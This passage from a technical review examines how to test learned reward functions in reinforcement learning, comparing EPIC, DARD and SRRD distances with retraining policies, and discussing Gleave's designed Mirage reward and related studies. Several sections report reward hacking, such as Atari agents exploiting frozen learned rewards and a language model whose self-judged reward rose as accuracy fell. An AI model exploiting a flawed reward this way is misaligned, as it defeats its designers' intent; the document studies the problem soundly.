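Adversarial IRL trains a policy, called the generator, along with the reward. In the training maze, Gleave reports returns of −5.43 for the state-only generator and −5.05 for the state-action one, as good as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze, but a tester who watched only the generators would have accepted both rewards.

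Gleave suggests that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator takes but fail on the different ones a new policy tries. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the state-action reward's distance of 930 under expert coverage, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.7. If the generator moves roughly as the expert does, the state-action reward is also poor on the generator's transitions.

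Another explanation lies in the algorithm itself. When the generator matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier can only guess. D is then one half everywhere, and the generator's training signal, log D − log(1 − D), is zero for every transition, so it no longer pushes the generator to change. The generator reached this point by training on a sequence of rewards, each adjusted to its latest mistakes, whereas a new policy trains only on the last one. The generator's success is therefore weak evidence that the final reward can train another policy to do the task.

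The state-only result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward did transfer to the test maze. Gleave and colleagues used a different, open-source implementation with mostly default settings, and adversarial IRL's results vary a lot between runs. The difference may therefore come from the software, the settings or the particular runs, so Gleave and colleagues' result is not good evidence that state-only rewards fail in general.

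### Mirage

The last row of the table is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed, rather than learned, to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one place, the mirage, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. The mirage is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall. An agent moving at random seldom gets there, and the expert almost never does, because the mirage is not on the way to the goal.

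Under random coverage, Mirage's distance is 17.0, less than half that of the best learned reward. Under expert coverage it is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself (which should be zero; the difference is probably due to rounding). Someone choosing among the five candidates by either distance would have picked Mirage. Yet policies trained on it scored −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Even in the training maze, retraining exposed an error that EPIC missed under two of the three coverage distributions.

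EPIC weights an error by how often the coverage distribution visits it. A policy in training looks for high reward and, once it has found the mirage, goes back. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the false reward exceeds the true one by δ standard deviations on a share p of the covered transitions, and that these are no better or worse than average under the true reward. The correlation between the two rewards is then

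ρ = 1/√(1 + δ²p(1 − p)).

With δ = 5, the distance is 0.018 (18 on the table's scale) if one in 20,000 covered transitions is near the mirage, and 0.40 (about 400) if one in 20 is. These frequencies are illustrative, but a change in coverage alone can produce a gap like the one between 17.0 and 397. For rare errors the distance is roughly δ√p/2, so visiting the error a hundred times less often makes the distance ten times smaller without changing the policy's incentive to go to the mirage.

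Under random coverage, the width of the 95% interval was a warning. The interval runs from 3.49 to 35.2 around a mean of 17.0, reaching more than 100% above the mean, while the intervals for the learned rewards are all within 1%. Probably most batches contained little or no data from near the mirage, and a few contained enough to raise the average. An interval this wide is a reason to collect more data from rarely visited places. Under expert coverage there was no such warning, because Mirage's interval, 0.02 to 0.09, is nearly the same as the true reward's.

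Under mixed coverage, Mirage came out at 397, about the same as the state-only reward at 404. The expert part of the mixture takes the agent round the wall, and the random part makes it stray from the route to the goal, so it often passes near the mirage. The researchers recommend this sort of coverage, but they had to train the expert on the true reward first, although one expert can be reused for any number of comparisons. They also knew where the mirage was. Even mixed coverage would have missed a false reward in a place that neither policy visits.

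Retraining has a similar limit, since a policy has to reach the mirage during training before the false reward can attract it. In this maze, a million steps of training were enough for that to happen. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including rollouts, is only predictive on the transitions it visits. Retraining is also likely to be better at finding places where the reward is too high than places where it is too low, because a policy avoids the latter.

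### Deliberately bad coverage

The researchers also tried four coverage distributions that a sensible tester would avoid:

- Shuffled: states, actions and next states drawn independently from random rollouts, so that the agent seems to teleport.
- Arbitrary: states and next states made of random numbers with no regard to the maze.
- Confined: random movement inside a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal half a unit away.
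- Wrong corner: rollouts of a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

| EPIC distance × 1,000 | Shuffled | Arbitrary | Confined | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preference | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

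Mirage comes out best in every column. In three of them it is practically indistinguishable from the true reward.

The averages in the table show EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changing under two of these distributions, though Gleave writes that it changes under only one. Confined coverage scrambles the order, and wrong-corner coverage swaps the two adversarial IRL rewards. The swap hardly matters, since both rewards are bad.

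A tester relying on the distances in the confined column would make a different kind of mistake, sending a good reward back for correction. The regression reward trained near-expert policies in both mazes, but its distance in this column is 705, almost the same as that of the failed state-only reward. The true reward probably varies very little inside such a small square, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation. Gleave and colleagues' rule of thumb that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar holds here for Mirage but fails for the good rewards.

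### The baselines, and what each check costs

The regression and preference rewards were also closer to the true reward than the adversarial IRL rewards when measured with the two simpler distances, ERC and NPEC, under all three ordinary coverage distributions. But with these distances, the size of the gap depended heavily on coverage. The state-only reward's NPEC distance was 96 times the preference reward's under random coverage, but only twice as large under expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC and stayed between 5 and 8 for EPIC. NPEC's search for the nearest equivalent reward was also unreliable. In theory, an NPEC distance can't exceed 1,000 on this scale, but the computed distance for the state-only reward under expert coverage was 2,706.

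Neither baseline reliably detected Mirage. NPEC gave it a distance of 0.68 under random coverage, lower than for any learned reward, but 597 under mixed coverage. ERC did slightly better under random coverage. It correctly ranked Mirage (35.3) as worse than preference (24.9) and regression (9.99), but still placed it much closer to these good rewards than to the bad ones (549 and 803).

Gleave and colleagues measured computing times on the simpler PointMass task, for 25 comparisons among five rewards:

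| Method | Time | Runs | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 3 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 30 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 131,072 episodes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 3 | 0.316 |
| Policy training (estimated) | 4 hours 6 minutes | 3 per reward | not applicable |

Elsewhere, Gleave gives 31 hours for the NPEC comparisons and does not explain the difference. By either figure, NPEC took longer than the policy training it was meant to replace.

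The estimate of policy training time uses a figure of 16 minutes 23 seconds for one policy. If a maze policy takes as long, training nine seeds for one reward in one maze takes about two and a half hours, and the full experiment, with six rewards in two mazes, takes nearly 30 hours when run one after another. One or two policies in the training maze would probably have been enough to catch Mirage, because its nine policies there did so badly on average (95% interval from −32 to −28.4). Training two would take roughly half an hour. A quick EPIC estimate takes 17 seconds but, with random coverage, would probably have ranked Mirage first.

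The more precise EPIC estimate takes about 1.07 billion evaluations of the reward, while training a policy for a million steps takes only a million. If the reward is a large neural network, EPIC could lose much of its speed advantage.

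## Rewards that work for one policy and fail for the next

In the maze experiment, adversarial IRL trained good policies together with its rewards, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did badly. A tester who reports a successful rollout should therefore say which policy was running and in which environment. The policy may have learned alongside the reward, or it may be a new one trained from scratch on the frozen reward, either in the same environment or in a changed one, as when Fu and colleagues moved the wall of their maze.

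Reward learning already produces a first policy, so watching that policy requires no further training. If a robot only has to work where it learned, its owner can keep the policy and discard the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method which offers only such a policy has done policy learning, with the reward as an aid. A reward worth keeping should also be able to train the next policy, perhaps with a better algorithm or a different network.

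### A better first policy and worse new ones

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a cost for large actions. The reward learner receives only pairs of clips, each 50 steps long, with a label for the better one. A program produces the labels from the true reward. If G₁ and G₂ are the total true rewards of the two clips, it picks the first with probability

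exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

A lead of 2 gives the better clip an 88% chance of winning.

Learning repeats a loop 50 times. The current policy produces clips, the program labels pairs of them, a neural network adjusts its reward to fit all the labels so far, and the policy trains on the new reward. The researchers varied how long the policy trained between rounds, with total budgets that included 1 million and 8 million steps. Every run used 2,000 comparisons. For each budget, they learned ten rewards in separate runs, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

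A larger budget raised the average true return of the first policies but lowered that of the new ones. A tester who watched the first policies would have chosen the 8-million-step setting, while one who retrained would have chosen the 1-million-step setting.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data cause these failures. In an example run with 8 million training steps, most clips came from the region of high true reward, whereas with 1 million steps they covered the whole range. This can happen because a larger budget gives the policy more training between rounds of comparisons. If training and comparisons are spread evenly over the rounds, each round has 40 comparisons, and the policy trains for 160,000 steps per round with the large budget and 20,000 with the small one. The policy therefore has less than 160,000 steps of training for only the first 40 comparisons with the large budget,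 compared with the first 320 with the small one.

The reward network learns little about how a stumble differs from a first step forward when it is trained on comparisons between good runs and slightly better ones. This does not affect the first policy, which, like the generator in adversarial IRL, has already learned from earlier versions of the reward. But a new policy starts by stumbling, and the finished reward may guide it poorly at that stage.

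This explanation remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not rebalance the clips and train again. They also did not find the effect in a 10×10 gridworld, where the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of training but new policies did no worse. Someone relying on the distance would have worried about a decline that had no visible effect on behaviour.

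Later work with language models gives the hypothesis some support. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a similar loop four times and got by far the best results when they trained each reward on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Part of the gain may come from having more data, because a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds did worse. Keeping old comparisons is not enough by itself. The HalfCheetah rewards were also trained on old comparisons, but with the large budget few of these came from a beginner policy.

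### A wrong reward or a slow teacher

McKinney and colleagues report only true returns for the HalfCheetah policies, so the failures could come from a wrong reward or from a sound one that gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the second possibility for language models. They proved that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the outputs that the starting policy is likely to produce. If this variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The same reward can vary widely over one policy's outputs and hardly at all over another's, so it can train the first policy quickly and the second very slowly, even if it ranks every output correctly. In their experiments, which reward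 model produced the largest true improvement depended on the starting model.

A tester who has a good policy can separate the two causes by scoring both policies with the learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues did this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), with 52,326 preference comparisons for each reward. In the table, a "good policy" is one trained on the true reward.

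| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, new policy | Success, good policy | Learned return, new policy | Learned return, good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks the new policy earned more learned reward than the good one, so policy training had worked and the reward was wrong. The learned feeding reward favoured a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller absolute distance. The two distances matched in the data because nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. Minimising the signed distance moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

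Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had earlier seen the same pattern in video games, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze the reward from the best run in each of nine games and trained new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents scored much worse than agents that had learned alongside the reward. The learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Such exploits persisted only when the reward was frozen, because otherwise the annotator could mark an exploit down as soon as the agent began to use it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the retraining test to rewards repaired with human preferences.

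### Two rooms and five networks

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20×20 grid environment that rules out slow learning as an explanation for failure. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The grid is small enough to compute a near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward, so if the new policy does badly, the learned reward is the cause.

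The first policies usually stayed inside, so the comparisons included little information about the outside room. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. When a single network represented the reward, some new policies did much better than the first policy from the same run, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy from its run. The first policies performed about the same in both versions, so watching them would not have shown that one kind of reward was safer to reuse.

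The failures came from the cells without data. The comparisons don't determine the reward there, so a network can give some of these cells a high value by chance. If one of those values exceeds the best value inside the room, the new policy leaves the room to collect it. Gleave and colleagues built Mirage by hand, but here ordinary reward learning produced false rewards of the same kind.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose a network's errors in 200 cells without data are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the best inside reward is 2.7 above the typical outside value. At least one of the 200 cells will then exceed the best inside reward about half the time. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the chance that a given cell exceeds that reward falls to about one in a billion.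 Errors in real networks are less independent, so the benefit is smaller.

Averaging does not remove errors that the networks share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward, which includes any bias common to all members. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average judgement of four models, including itself, improved at mathematics for a while, but then its accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising. In the two-room grid, the five networks could make different mistakes because they lacked data, but if the data are misleading, all five can learn the same mistake.

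### The wrong feature and the right behaviour

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a mistake of this sort in a gridworld. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for covering it. They trained a network on runs of an expert policy to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each step.

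The researchers measured how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the second image. Once the agent covers the goal, that image no longer shows where the goal was, so the network could not be detecting whether the agent had reached it. The researchers guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is, and confirmed this with images they made themselves. When they deleted the goal, the network output about 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and let the agent cover one of the two, it output about 0 although the true reward was 1.

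They then trained new policies in a grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, yet the new policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Covering one goal still left fewer goals visible, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The EPIC distance between the two rewards would probably also have been small if it were computed only on transitions from this grid, because there the learned reward is close to a shifted and rescaled copy of the true one.

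Michaud and colleagues also describe, but did not test, adding an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. This would break the learned reward, because the agent would follow it straight to the object and the true return would be 0. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a household version of the problem. A person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, intending to teach it to keep liquids away from electronics, but the robot may learn only to avoid laptops.

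The table gives the decision a tester would have reached about each reward.

| Learned reward | Watching the first policy | New policy, same environment | New policy, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 8 million steps | Accept | Reject | Not tried |
| Two rooms, one network | Accept | Varies between runs | Not tried |
| Two rooms, five networks | Accept | Accept | Not tried |
| Goal block | No such policy | Accept | Accept with two goals; reject with the goal-removing object (predicted) |

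Retraining can also make a flawed reward look sound. In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that their learned reward relied mainly on the score display. A policy trained on this reward with the display present achieved 41% of the return of one trained on the true reward. Without the display, the learned reward became noisy, but the policy achieved 58%. In Breakout, the learned reward correctly followed the ball, but policies trained on it achieved only 39% with the display and 35% without. A tester who relied on these percentages would have judged the Seaquest reward at least as sound as the Breakout one.

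### Reusing rewards on real robots

Retraining matters more now that researchers build rewards for reuse. *Robometer* (Liang et al., 2026) presents a general reward model that scores robot videos and is meant to work for new tasks and robots. Most policies trained on such a model will not have been used to produce it.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, froze this model and used it to improve a policy for opening the middle one of several drawers. The policy had already learned from demonstrations, which made the test easier than starting from scratch. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own signal of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of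 error. On a real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 8% before training. A tester who recorded only the success rate would have approved the reward, because the fault was visible only when failures were sorted by type.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, trained policies on a real robot arm in changed surroundings. With a visual reward called ReWiND-CT, the arm opened a box in 8 of 20 attempts after 20 minutes of training and in all 20 after 40 minutes. The researchers then kept the reward but replaced the box with one of a different colour, texture and size. After 30 minutes of training, the arm failed all 20 attempts, and it failed all 20 with another new box too. With the researchers' own reward, which follows the movement of objects instead of judging whole images, the arm opened the two new boxes in 18 and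 17 of 20 attempts after the same training time. The arm could therefore learn to open both boxes in 30 minutes, so ReWiND-CT probably caused the failures.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why data from a single environment can leave such faults in place. No number of demonstrations from one environment can determine the rewards of unreachable states or rule out potential-based shaping. Such shaping normally leaves the best policy unchanged even when the dynamics change, but their rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the shaping term has to use the average potential of the next state under the training dynamics. Under other dynamics that average changes, so the added term is no longer shaping and can change the best policy.

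They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random environments and measured the worst loss of return over 1,000 unseen environments.

| Source of the demonstrations | Loss, evenly varied training set | Loss, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Ten environments in rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Ten environments, chosen by the algorithm | 0.029 | 0.126 |

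When the ten environments were about equally different from one another, nearly all of the gain came from using all ten. When some were near-duplicates and others unusual, the algorithm's choice of environments mattered more. In a separate maze task, the algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another. A tester choosing changed environments might also include some where the task is impossible. If every goal is walled off, a policy trained on a sound reward should not favour any reachable cell, so a policy that heads for a particular one was trained on a false reward.

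## Learned rewards compared on impossible or unrecorded transitions

EPIC's canonical form includes impossible transitions, where a learned reward is as unreliable as it was in the cells without data in the two-room grid. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot that jumps across a room in one time step. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, since they may become possible if the dynamics change. A 3×3 grid with five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of cell, action and next cell, but only 45 are possible on a dry floor. The other 360 do no harm when the reward is handwritten, like Cliff, because the programmer's rule gives sensible values there too. But a learned reward's values for those 360 are guesses, and they make up most of the average.

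### Drawing next states from the dynamics

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a transition model to choose the next states. The model can be a simulator, or a network that has learned to predict what each action does. Both canonical forms start from the reward for the transition itself, add one average and subtract two others. With E for the average over random draws, these are:

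| Step | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Add | γE[R(s', A, S')] | γE[R(s', A, S'')] |
| Subtract | E[R(s, A, S')] | E[R(s, A, S')] |
| Subtract (last term) | γE[R(S, A, S')] | γE[R(S', A, S'')] |

In EPIC, S and S' can be any states. In DARD, S' is a state that the action A leads to from s, and S'' is a state that A leads to from s'. The rest of the calculation is the same.

DARD's last term can still depend on impossible transitions. It uses the reward for moving from S' to S'', but S' follows s while S'' follows s', so the robot may not be able to get from one to the other in a single step. The term has this form so that shaping cancels. The averages over moves from s' and from s cancel the potentials of those two states but leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'), and the term for moving from S' to S'' cancels both parts. If the term instead used a state that really follows S', that state would have a different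 average potential from S'', and some shaping would remain.

Suppose a robot in a corridor of 100 cells can move one cell left or right or stay where it is, and the reward depends only on its positions before and after the move. If an evaluator picks two cells at random, as in EPIC, they are too far apart for a single move 97% of the time. DARD uses a transition model, so its averages over moves from s and s' contain no impossible moves. For a step to the right in the middle of the corridor, three of the nine pairs in DARD's last term are too far apart for a single move, but the cells in those pairs are only two or three cells apart.

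Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus a small error, w times the squared distance moved. On an ordinary step the error is w, but with γ = 0.95 the error changes EPIC's canonical reward by 216w more for the step from cell 1 to cell 2 than for the step from cell 50 to cell 51. For DARD, the difference between those two steps is 1.3w. If true rewards are around 1 and w is 0.01, the network is wrong by about 1% on every move the robot can make, yet in EPIC's canonical form the error outweighs the true reward.

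### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent accelerates towards a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They lengthened Reacher's time step and added a reward for being at the target, so that neighbouring transitions would differ more in reward. DARD depends on such differences, so these changes favour it.

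They fitted a regression reward to transitions labelled with a shaped version of the true reward, and a preference reward to comparisons between short segments. They fitted a second regression reward to data that included random jumps between states, like the transitions that EPIC evaluates. They also wrote a reward by hand that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. For each reward, they trained policies from scratch for 8 million steps in Bouncing Balls and 10 million in Reacher. They repeated everything from data collection onwards five times.

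The table gives distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, under random coverage. Returns are true returns, and higher is better.

| Reward | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | Return, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True, with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
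| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Regression, with random jumps | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Preference | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards give the clearest evidence that impossible transitions raise the EPIC distance. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on either reward performed equally well, but adding random jumps to the reward's training data cut the distance from 690 to 14.4. A distance of 690 is close to the 707 that indicates no correlation, so a tester relying on EPIC would have rejected a reward that worked. The preference reward in Bouncing Balls has an even larger EPIC distance, yet its policies beat those trained on the true reward, which is harder to learn from because it has no shaping.

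The effect in Bouncing Balls is probably larger than usual. The researchers gave the networks squared distances between states as inputs because such features go badly wrong on long jumps, much like the error term in the corridor. In Reacher, the networks received the plain states and action, and the regression reward's EPIC distance was much smaller, at 182.

Reacher is the better test of whether a distance can identify the bad reward. Policies trained on the regression reward returned 82.3, while those trained on the preference reward returned only 32.8. Yet the EPIC distance is larger for the regression reward, 182 against 165. With five runs, this difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to separate the two rewards than that it reliably reverses them. DARD ranks them correctly, 49.7 against 63.5, and that difference is nearly five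 times its standard error. Under expert coverage, EPIC again fails to separate them (175 and 170), and DARD again ranks them correctly (184 and 251).

The preference reward's DARD distance is only 28% larger than the regression reward's, but its return is 60% lower. Expressed as correlations with the true reward, the two distances are 0.992 and 0.995, and few people would expect the robot to fail at 0.992. A fixed cutoff would not separate good rewards from bad ones either. A distance of 110 goes with good policies in Bouncing Balls, and in Reacher the good reward has a distance of 184 under expert coverage, while the bad one has a distance of 63.5 under random coverage. DARD can rank candidate rewards within one environment and one coverage distribution, but a tester with a single corrected reward has no other candidate to compare it with.

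The low return also doesn't prove that the preference reward describes the wrong task, since training may have failed on it. Wulfe and colleagues saw this happen in another experiment, where they generated 128 rewards for Reacher by giving random weights to the distance from the target, the size of the action and being at the target. Rewards with small DARD distances usually led to high returns, but a few produced poor policies. Most of these few relied heavily on the bonus for reaching the target, which an untrained arm rarely collects, and earlier experiments suggested that longer training would have worked. In these cases, the distance was a better guide to the reward than the rollout. However, all 128 rewards were formulas, so this experiment isn't evidence about a network's errors on impossible transitions.

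### Errors in the transition model

Outside a simulator, researchers have to learn the transition model from data. Wulfe and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state and computed the distances again. In Reacher under random coverage, the distances for the regression and preference rewards were 46.6 and 63.4, almost the same as before. Under expert coverage, the distance fell from 184 to 143 for the regression reward and from 251 to 210 for the preference reward, so their order stayed the same but both looked better than they should have.

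The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, where a tiny movement decides whether the arm gets the bonus. The learned model predicted slightly too much movement, putting the tip clearly outside the bonus zone, where the learned rewards made fewer mistakes. A model can therefore shift the distance noticeably even when it looks nearly perfect. In a video on the project page for *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, the predicted arm almost exactly overlaps the real one except in some fast movements.

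A bad transition model can't create a distance between a reward and its shaped or rescaled copy, because the potentials cancel whichever next states the model supplies. The model's errors matter only when the rewards differ by more than shaping and scale. If the model predicts impossible next states, the distance again depends on the unreliable reward values that DARD was meant to avoid. If it never predicts some event that can happen, the distance may miss a difference in how the two rewards treat that event. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that was trained on very few collisions and never predicts one. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then have a distance of zero, unless the coverage distribution contains collisions.

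### Where neighbouring transitions look alike

DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze in which Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. The regression reward's DARD distance was 195 under random coverage and 480 under expert coverage, while its EPIC distance was 14.8 and 34.2. The maze has short time steps and a smooth reward, so the reward is nearly the same whatever the agent does next. DARD subtracts the average reward of neighbouring transitions. When their rewards are nearly the same, this removes most of the signal and leaves the network's noise.

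Suppose the true reward varies by about 1 across the maze but by only 0.01 between neighbouring transitions, and the network's errors are also about 0.01 and unrelated from one transition to the next. The distance between the two rewards is 0.005 when they are compared directly. Removing the neighbourhood average leaves the true variation and the errors the same size, so the correlation drops to about 0.71 and the distance rises to 0.38. Consistent with this explanation, making the time step five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 16.3 and 47.5.

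PointMaze also suits EPIC. The true reward there does not depend on the next state, so the learned networks mostly do not depend on it either, and an impossible next state does little harm. The learned rewards also contained little shaping. EPIC's good results in the maze are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that it works for learned rewards in general.

EPIC's comparison applies to any future dynamics, but it uses reward values that training never constrained. DARD uses more reliable values, but its comparison applies only to the dynamics in the transition model. For the handwritten reward with noise on impossible transitions, EPIC gives a distance of 642 from the true reward and DARD gives 0. EPIC is correct if any transition might become possible, and DARD is correct if the robot will keep moving as it does now. DARD's assumption is usually more realistic, since robots won't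 start jumping across rooms, but it fits poorly when a robot is about to work on a different floor or with a new gripper. A tester who knows what will change can put the new dynamics into the transition model, because shaping cancels under any model. The learned reward may still be unreliable on the new transitions.

Wulfe and colleagues also suggest using the distance to compare a retrained reward with the version already in service, which doesn't require the true reward. A large distance is a reason to inspect the transitions on which the two rewards differ before deployment. Some distance is desirable after a correction, because a correction that had no effect would give a distance of zero.

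### Recordings with gaps

A learned reward network can at least return a value for any transition, whereas a dataset of recorded rewards has values only for the transitions that people have labelled or an archive has logged. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes reward distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards, since nobody then has to train a policy. But such datasets usually have gaps. On a 20×20 grid with four one-step moves, the agent can make at most 1,600 of the 640,000 combinations of cell, action and next cell, so even a complete recording covers at most 0.25% of them.

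Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, use an example with eight states and one action to show how missing transitions affect EPIC. Every transition has a reward of 1, plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20. They drew new potentials 1,000 times and computed EPIC's canonical reward for the same transition each time. Since only the shaping changed, the canonical reward should have stayed the same.

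| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of the canonical reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 33% | 2.84 |
| 77% | 7.36 |

With 77% of transitions missing, the leftover shaping is typically seven times as large as the reward underneath, because EPIC's averages still divide by the full number of transitions. Suppose state s has a potential of 20, so shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 20. EPIC restores this amount by subtracting the average reward for leaving s. If the recording has only two of the eight transitions out of s, EPIC adds up two rewards but divides by eight, so it restores only 5 and the remaining 15 stays in the canonical reward.

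Dividing by the number of recorded transitions would restore the full 20, but the recorded next states of s generally differ from those of s', so their potentials would not cancel. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried this version and found that it helped all the distances when coverage was low, but EPIC and DARD still did worse than the researchers' own method.

### Extra terms to cancel the leftovers

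That method is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Its canonical form begins much like EPIC's but uses only states that follow one another in the recording:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

S₁ stands for the states recorded after s', and S₂ for those recorded after s, leaving out final states. S₃ stands for all states in which any recorded transition starts, and S₄ for the states that follow them. These two give the formula a view of the whole recording, whereas DARD stays close to s and s'. Four potentials remain:

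γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

SRRD removes them with four more terms. S₅ stands for the states that follow S₁, and S₆ for the states that follow S₂.

| Added term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γ²Φ(S₆) + γΦ(S₂) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ³Φ(S₅) + γ²Φ(S₄) |

Each row cancels one of the four leftovers, and the new potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel between rows. In the last two rows, the second state need not follow the first, so many of those transitions will be missing, though some will be present because S₃ contains all of S₂ and S₄ contains all of S₁. SRRD therefore has missing transitions too, but they affect fewer of its terms.

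Nyanhongo and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the leftover shaping relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this ratio is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that no transitions are missing where one state really does follow the other. It is weaker support than it looks, because in the worst case the proof gives the same limit on the leftover shaping, 2M, for all three methods. The ratios differ only because the proof divides this limit by the number of remaining terms times Z, and SRRD has six terms left where DARD has three and EPIC two. Nyanhongo and colleagues also warn that the order may not hold in practice, so the case for SRRD rests on its experiments.

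### Equivalent rewards and unknown agents

Nyanhongo and colleagues ran their main test on a 20×20 grid and a gridded version of Bouncing Balls. They took a reward and a shaped copy of it, recorded separate random runs for each, and computed the distance between the two rewards using only the transitions that appeared in both recordings. The correct distance is 0. They varied the number of runs from 1 to 2,000 and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

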